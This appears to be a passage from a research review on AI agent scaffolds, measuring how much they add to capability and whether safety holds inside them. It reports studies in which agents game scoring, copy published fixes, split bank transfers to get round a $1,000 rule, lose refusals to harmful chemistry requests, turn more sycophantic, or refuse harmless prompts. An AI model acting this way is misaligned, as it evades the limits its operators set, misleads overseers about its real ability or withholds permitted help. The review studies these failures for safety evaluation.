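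The coding agent may have refused less simply because its prompt had grown longer. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation with agents that gathered experience only from harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests from a benchmark called BrowserART. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the retrieved memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the agents carried out.

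| Model | No memory | With memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length made little difference, so the content of the memories must account for most of the increase. The memories described ways to complete tasks and included no examples of declining one. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, and attributed most of them to this bias towards action. On a benchmark of household tasks, however, 18% to 39% of the switches reflected greater competence rather than less caution, because the agent had learned the right output format from its memories and could now carry out a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to complete.

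Adding memories of refusals limited the decline, but the agents then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories only as references, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison between agents that update themselves and unchanged agents. It places agents in a simulated personal assistant's workspace, with linked emails, calendars, and health and financial records. An agent first does ordinary tasks and may update its standing instructions, memory procedures or skills. The agent and a copy without the updates are then tested on new tasks that can be completed safely. Updates raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but the updated agents failed on safety in 43.9% of tests, and the unchanged agents in none.

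That contrast greatly overstates the difference, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which only the updated agent failed. Across all 3,435 candidate tasks the search generated, the updated agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the unchanged ones 833 (24%). This is a fairer estimate, although the search still influenced which candidates it included.

Skills and tools failed in 56% of the selected tests, standing instructions in 39% and memory in 37%. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to. Updated instructions often failed because a rule meant for one task began with "always". Memory failures often involved outdated information, or facts with no remaining note of where they applied.

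Pruning can also remove safety information from memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a system that keeps memories only if they improve task performance will gradually drop those that record a safety constraint. Such a memory rarely helps to complete a task, so its usefulness score stays low until the constraint is needed.

### Does the quality of feedback explain the difference?

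Some self-written layers help a lot and others do harm. The quality of the feedback behind them may explain the difference. The playbook experiments allow a fairly direct test, because Zhang and colleagues built playbooks with and without access to the correct answers. Besides AppWorld, they used two financial tasks. FiNER requires labelling terms in company filings with one of 139 types, and Formula requires calculations. The figures are percentages.

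| Task | No playbook | Built with correct answers | Built without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, built in advance | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| FiNER, built in advance | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| FiNER, updated during the test | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
| Formula, built in advance | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Formula, updated during the test | 67.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |

On AppWorld, the agent runs code and gets an error when something goes wrong, so it loses little without the correct answers. In FiNER, no such error reveals a wrong label, so without the answers the gain almost disappears, or turns into a loss as the playbook fills with mistaken lessons. Formula fits this pattern less well, perhaps because a model can catch a bad calculation more easily than a bad label.

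Skills follow a similar pattern. SkillsBench found that skills written before any attempt lowered scores, and Tan and colleagues' initial skills made little difference until they were revised using test results. More detailed feedback also seems to help. Tan and colleagues' system repaired 24 of the 52 failed tasks, but 19 when they removed the instruction labels and kept the test results and the limit on attempts.

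Good feedback isn't enough if the system discards what it has learned, as happens in context collapse. *Hyperagents* provides a more controlled example, a variant that received the same feedback scores as the full system but replaced each agent with its successor instead of keeping an archive. The variant's median score on paper review stayed at 0, compared with 0.71 for the full system.

Feedback quality explains the safety results only if "quality" includes what the feedback measures. The tests in the coding experiment correctly showed whether a repair worked, but they did not measure whether the agent would still refuse a harmful request. The customer who received the unreasonable refund really was satisfied. Measuring the same things more accurately would not have prevented either failure.

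But behaviour that the feedback ignores doesn't always get worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that rewrote their own scaffolds, and measured how often they gamed the scoring on programming tasks outside the selection benchmark. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% and then 32% for later ones. For a scaffold that people had designed, it was 39%. The selection score did not reward this change, and the experiment did not identify which rewrites caused it.

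## How much capability a scaffold adds

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50% by rewriting its own scaffold, while AGENTS.md files made no clear difference to coding results. Comparisons of whole scaffolds also conflict. Some studies found that changing the scaffold matters more than changing the model, while others found that it changes results about as much as rerunning the same agent does. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared and how they measured it.

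### Three measures

Two scaffolds around the same model usually differ in both pass rate and cost, so a fair comparison holds either pass rate or cost fixed. Pass rate at fixed cost is the share of tasks each scaffold solves on the same budget, such as $1 per task. Cost at fixed pass rate is the cost of solving the same share of tasks with each scaffold. If one scaffold solves 60% of tasks at $0.50 per task and another solves 60% at $5 per task, the first is ten times cheaper at that pass rate.

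Many comparisons of a model with and without a scaffold don't hold spending fixed. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning over long collections of documents and code. On one task, GPT-5.6-sol was right 94% of the time when called directly and 96% inside OpenCode, but the cost per problem rose from $0.65 to $1.37. The same money would have paid for two direct calls, so the extra two percentage points may not be worth much.

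The third measure, compute-equivalent gain, compares a scaffold with extra training. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the scaffold, and a model of the same family would need training compute C′ to reach the same score without it, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the scaffold improved the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

### The first systematic estimate

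Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They applied it to techniques that developers use after initial training, including prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolds. They worked from published results and ran no experiments. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20.

Davidson and colleagues take their main figure for a scaffold from LATS, a program that explores possible actions as a branching tree and searches the promising branches more. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the scaffold's gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per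 problem. They put the gain on HotpotQA at about 400 times, but they got that figure by fitting a curve to only two data points and call it very uncertain.

The measure is meaningless when a scaffold makes a new task possible. One 2023 system used GPT-4 to operate laboratory equipment and synthesise chemicals. No amount of training would let a bare model do that, so C′ does not exist. The measure also doesn't reflect how many tasks improve, since more training helps a model with many tasks while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. These estimates are now mostly of historical interest because they describe models built before developers routinely trained them to reason at length and use tools.

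### What the scaffold is compared with

The largest recent estimates come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and reports cost alongside accuracy. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench.

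Gundlach and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data for 18 models. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of AI performance falls roughly tenfold a year, so they equate this hundredfold saving with about two years of progress. Price and benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores, and adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

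Both results depend on the general-purpose scaffold used for comparison, which makes the model take every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the specialised scaffolds would have an even larger advantage over a general-purpose scaffold without tool calls. They also warn that the specialised scaffolds may be fitted too closely to their benchmarks to do as well on other tasks.

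How much a scaffold adds depends on the baseline. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an automated process revised a scaffold over ten rounds, starting from an agent with only a command line. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The paper also reports results for three human-designed scaffolds.

| Baseline | Pass rate | Gain from the evolved scaffold |
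|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 47.2% | 29.8 points |
| Terminus-2 | 62.9% | 14.1 points |
| Command line only | 69.7% | 7.3 points |
| Codex | 71.9% | 5.1 points |

The same scaffold therefore adds either 5 or 30 points, depending on the baseline. The command-line agent also beat two of the three human-designed scaffolds, so a more elaborate scaffold isn't necessarily better.

Even the 7.3-point gain is probably too high for new tasks, because Lin and colleagues tuned the scaffold on these 89 tasks and reported the best version. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the scaffold raised the pass rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though it used 12% fewer tokens. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) also points out that part of the method looks for existing scaffolds that suit the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from borrowed solutions.

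### How much is chance

A 3-point gain from a single run may be luck, because an agent's results usually vary between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, found larger differences between scaffolds on the same tasks, of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

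Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent, while switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. No scaffold was best for every model.

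The choice of scaffold made a real difference for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, probably in part because it doesn't continue a response that reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

METR also found little benefit from commercial scaffolds. It compared time horizons, meaning the length of task an agent completes half the time, and repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but neither difference is statistically significant.

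METR's test may be somewhat unfair to the commercial products, because they were built for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 specialised for coding.

These results are compatible with the large gains on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, because METR, like Liu and Han, compared scaffolds that all let the model run commands, read the results and try again. Once a scaffold supports this well, further engineering seems to add much less, at least on coding tasks.

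### Accuracy and cost

Scaffolds with similar pass rates can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands with two models on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1,147,740 versus 28,142 with Qwen 3.6 Plus).

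The 40-fold difference is probably an overestimate. With Qwen, Goose solved 48% of the tasks and took about 18 turns per attempt, using roughly 750 tokens per turn. An agent that resends its growing context every turn would normally use far more, which suggests that the count for Goose leaves some tokens out. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap. Prompt caching would also make the price difference smaller than the token difference.

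When Liu and Han priced each type of token separately, the differences between scaffolds were smaller but still substantial. On the 45 hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Across two GLM runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per success, and OpenCode succeeded in 36 at 1.36 yuan, though the difference of five successes could easily be chance.

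A lightweight scaffold can use more tokens than a heavier one. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task and Claude Code took 104, so mini-SWE-agent used more tokens overall.

### Context windows and task length

A scaffold can help a great deal when the model is short of context space. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The basic version kept the whole history and stopped when the context window was full. The other shortened older tool results and intervened when the agent kept repeating a failed action. The table shows how many of the 169 tasks each version solved.

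| Context window | Basic version | Modified version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | +17.2 points |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | +6.5 points |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | −0.6 points |

The gain disappeared once the history fitted in the window. It also required more computation. With the smallest window, the modified version processed 80.7 million prompt tokens and the basic version 37.8 million, because the basic version often stopped early. The modified version solved more tasks, but it used about 1.12 million prompt tokens per solved task, compared with 0.88 million for the basic version.

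Longer tasks give a scaffold more opportunities to help. In the earlier example of errors adding up, checking every step raised the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%. Over five steps, the same check would raise it only from 95.1% to 97.5%.

In a preregistered study on GAIA, Starace found some evidence that the choice of scaffold matters more on harder tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 3 percentage points on the easier level and 28 on the harder one, where accuracy ranged from 56% to 84%. These figures leave out runs affected by a fault in the provider's software. Counting those runs as failures changes the gaps to 13 and 14 points, so the effect of difficulty is uncertain. Differences in the scaffolds' tools may also explain part of the 28-point gap.

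In METR's tests, elaborate products gave no clear advantage even on long tasks, so the results don't fit a simple rule that longer tasks need better scaffolds. The time horizon also barely changed when METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

### Models trained with a particular scaffold

A model may depend on the scaffold its developer used during training. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another, though their scores varied much less between scaffolds before fine-tuning.

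Scaffolds can also become specialised for a model. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that performance fell when researchers swapped scaffolds optimised for different models. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an automated process improved Claude Code for LongCat-2.0. With that model, the average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for the optimisation and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type. With GPT-5.5, it rose by only 0.03. The scaffold from Lin and colleagues transferred better to other models, adding 5.1 to 10.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2 for models from three other families.

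It's unclear how much commercial products benefit from this kind of matching. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench. But in Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Code's lead of about 2 points on the larger set was not significant.

### Why percentage points can mislead

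Claude Code's 2-point lead over mini-SWE-agent (95.1% to 93.1%) is larger than it looks, because both pass rates are close to 100%. One way to compare gains at different levels is to convert each pass rate p into odds, p/(1 − p), which is the number of successes per failure.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the rise from 69.7% to 77.0% increased the odds of passing from 2.30 to 3.35, a factor of 1.46. The difference between 93.1% and 95.1% corresponds to odds of 13.5 and 19.4, a factor of 1.44. In odds, this 2-point difference is therefore about as large as the 7.3-point rise. Multiplying the odds by 1.46 would raise a pass rate of 50% to 59.3%, but would raise one of 95% only to 96.5%.

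Gundlach and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds for this reason. Converting to this scale doesn't make an uncertain difference any more certain. Percentage points are still the better measure for a company that wants to know how many more tasks an agent will finish.

### When scaffolds reorder leaderboards

If a scaffold helps some models more than others, it can change which model ranks first. Gundlach and colleagues found that the ranking stayed largely the same on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks. However, Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in which the ranking stayed stable even though the scores changed.

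Whether the scaffold or the model matters more depends partly on how close the models are in capability. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, with two runs each. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. In six of nine comparisons of two models across two scaffolds, changing the scaffold reversed which model did better.

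But Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar leaderboard scores and designed the scaffolds to differ, so a high ratio was likely. Three of the six reversals also depend on half-point leads, a difference of one attempt out of 200. Liu and Han cite a benchmark with a wider range of models, on which scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold and 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model. Changing the scaffold can easily reverse a 3-point lead between models, but is much less likely to reverse a 20-point one.

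### The elicitation argument

The size of these effects matters for safety because developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in such a test. If the testers use a weak scaffold, the model may fail a task it could complete with a better one. After release, anyone with access can build that better scaffold at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't then withdraw the model.

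*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, where the developer introduces protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. To decide how large this buffer should be, the developer needs to estimate how much scaffolding will improve.

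Better elicitation has produced large gains in the past. Starace cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with limited elicitation and 62.2% with more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which better elicitation made much more difference than moving to a newer model version.

A benchmark score can also overstate what a model can do. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents had web access, and 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Treating a score as a lower bound on capability assumes that the agent solved the problem itself.

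### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

An optimistic reply is that the gap will shrink as models improve, because a strong model can plan, check its work and recover from errors without a program making it do so. Pham and colleagues' results fit this prediction. The table compares direct calls with the best of four scaffolds for each model.

| Model | Direct call | Best scaffold | Gain | Increase in odds |
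|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 38.5% | 38.5 points | Undefined |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 33 points | 7.0 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 3.0 times |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60% | 68% | 8 points | 1.4 times |

Weaker models gain more from scaffolds even when the gains are measured in odds, so the pattern isn't just a result of GPT-5.6-sol having less room to improve. Epoch AI also reports larger scaffold effects for weaker models. On a task that involved finding equivalent programs, though, the OpenCode scaffold lowered GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy from 44% to 0%. A weak model won't necessarily gain much either, since Kimi-K2.6 scored at most 1.5% in every condition.

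Starace predicted the same pattern but didn't find it. Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder GAIA tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that an extra layer for tracking progress helped both Qwen 3.7-Plus and Claude Opus 4.7 on long computer tasks.

Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved, which suggests that models still need them. This is weak evidence, because software often grows without becoming more useful. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, tested with a fixed model, brought no significant improvement but nearly doubled token use. In their own test, Claude Opus 5 did about as well in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one.

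Training can move some of a scaffold's benefits into the model. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on runs from an improved scaffold. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the gains from training added to those from the scaffold, while for a 9-billion-parameter model, training replaced the scaffold's gain. But on a set of web tasks where the scaffold had helped by changing what the model saw, the model did not learn the improvement.

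This suggests that models may stop needing the parts of a scaffold that enforce good working habits, such as planning stages and reminders to check work. They will always need the parts that supply information or carry out actions, since even a very capable model needs a program to open a file. Gundlach and colleagues say future models might build whatever tools they need, but expect scaffolds to stay at least as important as they are now.

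The elicitation argument could still be right even if elaborate scaffolds add little to today's best models on ordinary coding tasks. It concerns the best scaffold that anyone will build while a model remains available, including for tasks the model can't yet do. Similar results from three existing products don't establish an upper limit on how much that scaffold could add.

### What would decide the question

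Researchers could directly test whether stronger models need less scaffolding by running several generations of models in the same scaffolds, from a plain command-line loop to one optimised for each model on tasks outside the test. Each combination of model and scaffold would get the same budget, and would be run several times to measure how much results vary by chance. The test tasks would need to be hard enough that the strongest model failed about half of them. If stronger models do need less scaffolding, the odds of success with the best scaffold divided by the odds with the plainest should fall towards 1 with each generation. If this ratio stays the same or rises, pre-release tests with simple scaffolds will keep understating what models can do.

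Such a test would need hundreds of tasks. Liu and Han calculate that one run per scaffold on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, the same design would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

Safety testers also need to know how much a model's measured abilities grow after release. Researchers could find out by repeating the original tests of a model from a year or two ago in the best current scaffold and comparing the scores. The study of 35 releases did something similar for one product, but it may have covered only a few weeks of development, because popular scaffolds can have more than two releases a day. It also tracked routine updates, whereas someone trying to get a dangerous ability out of a model would optimise the scaffold for that purpose.

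## Whether safety behaviour survives inside a scaffold

Developers often test a model's safety without a scaffold. They check whether it refuses harmful requests, contradicts a user who is wrong and avoids biased assumptions about people. The results apply to a product only if the model behaves the same way inside the product's scaffold.

Researchers can test this by keeping the weights and the user's request fixed and measuring how often a behaviour occurs with and without the scaffold. The difference is

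Δ = (rate with scaffold) − (rate without scaffold).

If a bare model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests and the same model in a scaffold gives them to 20%, Δ is +18 percentage points. When the rate counts safe answers, a negative Δ means the model gave fewer of them in the scaffold. Δ measures the effect of the whole scaffold, including its prompts, so it doesn't show which part caused the change. The scaffold may also rewrite or split the request before the model receives it.

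### Three scaffolds and four benchmarks

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared direct calls with three scaffolds across six models, using 60,112 scored answers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select a favourable analysis afterwards.

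The first scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the second, a multi-agent scaffold, a critic reviewed each answer for safety and accuracy, and the first agent could then revise it once. In the third, a map-reduce scaffold, one call split the question for the workers and a final call merged their answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a sycophancy set for agreement with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses 125 harmful prompts and answers 375 harmless ones that may look harmful. The table shows the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points.

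| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Direct calls gave safe answers 75.9% of the time overall. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences under 2 percentage points as negligible, and the confidence intervals for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both fell within that margin. Map-reduce fell far outside it, with about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

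ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold have small average effects, but their effects on individual benchmarks are larger. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons in the table are reliably within 2 points. The multi-agent scaffold scored lower on BBQ and higher on TruthfulQA, so a different mix of questions would have produced a different average.

Some of these changes are also hard to describe as gains or losses in safety. In BBQ, some passages contain the answer, and for the others the right response is that nobody can tell. The multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage left the answer open, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer. This pattern looks more like excessive caution than bias.

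The improvement on the refusal benchmark under map-reduce has the opposite problem, because three-quarters of the benchmark's prompts are harmless and a system can score better by refusing less of everything. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of harmless prompts when called directly and 37.1% under map-reduce, which is a real improvement. But Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2% under map-reduce.

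### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Suppose a multiple-choice question describes two people at a computer shop and asks which of them is bad with technology. The passage doesn't give the answer, and one of the options is "Cannot be determined". A map-reduce scaffold might have one worker assess what the passage implies about each person's technical skill. That worker isn't given the "Cannot be determined" option and may guess. The final call has the original question and all the options, but also the worker's guess.

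Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to see what happened to the answer options. Half of the original questions contained option markers, but only 8 of the 423 worker inputs did. In a separate test on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt. The table shows the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
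|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options therefore explain much of the loss for most of these models, but not for Llama 4. The estimate isn't exact, because the new prompts also told workers to consider the options, and that instruction could have helped by itself.

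Open-ended questions don't generally make models look less safe. When Gringras asked matched questions in both formats, the open-ended answers scored as safer, by 4.8 points on BBQ and 19.6 points on sycophancy. The gaps partly reflect different scoring methods, because a judge model scored the open-ended answers and a program checked the multiple-choice ones. Map-reduce mixes the two formats, with workers answering open-ended questions and the final call turning their answers into a multiple-choice response.

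### Why a small share of variance can hide large effects

Scaffold type explains only 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. A rough calculation shows why the scaffold figure is so small. If each safe answer counts as 1 and each unsafe one as 0, and about 74% are safe, the variance of individual answers is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The average safe rates in the four conditions were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. The variance of these averages is about 0.0009, which is a little under 0.5% of the variance of individual answers.

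So even a 7-point drop in one condition explains very little of the variation in yes-or-no answers. The choice of benchmark explains more, mainly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. With direct calls, 90.8% of answers to BBQ questions were safe, but only 33.8% of answers to sycophancy questions were.

Averaging also cancels out changes in opposite directions. The next table shows the share of sycophancy questions on which each model resisted the user's opinion. It omits Gemini because a different version of the model served those requests.

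| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

On the same questions, map-reduce narrowed the gap between Opus and Llama 4 from 38 points to 2.4, yet the average across all five models rose by only 0.4 points. Anyone who chose Opus for its resistance to sycophancy would lose most of its advantage over Llama 4 by putting it in this scaffold.

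One possible reason is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated details of the user's politics, values or opinions. Answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions included these details and 60.3% when they didn't. Opus's sub-questions included them for about half of the items and Llama 4's for about a quarter. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. It also doesn't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 included these details about as rarely as Llama 4 but improved far less.

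### Five science agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, studied harmful requests more directly. They put four GPT models into five scaffolds for scientific research and submitted 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each. A request counted as successful if at least one of the three answers was harmful. The table gives the success rate for plainly worded requests.

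| Model | Bare model | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

With 50 requests, one extra success adds 2 percentage points, so many of these differences could be chance. The increases for GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, Biomni and ChemToolAgent are too large to be chance. Counting a request as successful if any of three attempts succeeds raises the figures, but the success rate per attempt follows a similar pattern. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 1.3% for the bare model to 50.0% in DrugAgent.

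The scaffolds hardly changed GPT-6-Luna's rate of harmful answers, but they did change how often it refused. It explicitly refused 46.0% of the time without a scaffold, 8.7% in DrugAgent and 64.7% in ChemToolAgent. Many of its answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful enough to count. Lee and colleagues warn that technical mistakes are unlikely to keep preventing harm as models improve. Under adaptive attack, the scaffolds generally made a much larger difference for the three newer models, including GPT-6-Luna.

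### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gringras found that two common scaffolds made little difference on average, while Lee and colleagues found that one scaffold raised harmful answers by 70 points. These results are compatible because only 125 of Gringras's 2,617 test items, about 5%, were harmful requests. The rest tested whether a model was accurate, unbiased, independent of the user's opinion or willing to answer harmless questions. A scaffold could therefore make a model much more willing to help with dangerous chemistry without noticeably changing Gringras's average.

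The scaffolds also differed. Gringras built simple versions of common designs, and only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool. Lee and colleagues used existing research agents with their own instructions and specialised tools. How a ReAct loop with a calculator behaves is poor evidence of how a product with access to laboratory software will behave.

Averaging would also make the chemistry results look milder. The mean increase across the 20 combinations of model and scaffold is 9.5 points, or 3.5 without DrugAgent. Such an average might help in comparing scaffolding in general with direct calls, but it would badly mislead a laboratory using DrugAgent with GPT-5.2.

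Scoring is weaker in the chemistry study by Lee and colleagues than in Gringras's study. Gringras used fixed answer keys to score 80.7% of the answers and a judge model for the rest. A second judge agreed with the first on about 95% of the rechecked answers. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for all three of their judges, so the judges may make the same mistakes, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers would work.

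Some of DrugAgent's answers may well have been useless. With GPT-5.2, it answered only 28% of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 62% for the bare model. But explicit refusals of the harmful requests fell from 98.7% to 18.7%, so the drop in refusals seems real even if the judges overestimated how dangerous the answers were.

The refusal counts are also less reliable because they come from a program that searches for certain keywords. Gringras found that a keyword-based scorer would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In one case, it gave a 14.2-point decline where scoring by a judge model gave a 3.6-point increase. A drop of 80 points is much less likely than a drop of 10 to be an artifact of keyword scoring.

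### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In a chat, harm usually comes from the text. An agent can also cause harm by doing something its user never authorised, even if its text is polite and accurate. Deleting a folder, for example, may be fine if the owner asked for it but disastrous otherwise. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues from this distinction that refusal is the wrong basis for agent safety, and that software outside the model should limit what an agent can do. The distinction is useful, but refusal still matters for agents because some requests are harmful whoever makes them.

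Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared models with and without tools in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments to get around this limit. When asked to transfer $2,000, a model without tools explained that the amount exceeded the limit, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000. Llama 3.1 never broke the rules when it could only reply in text, but with tools it broke or tried to break them in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed.

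The study covers one task and two older models. The size of the change depended heavily on the request. When given tools, the other model, Mistral 7B, broke or tried to break the rules in 76% of cases where the request was ambiguous, but never when the request had no complicating details. When the request was framed as an emergency, the rate was 18% both in text and with tools.

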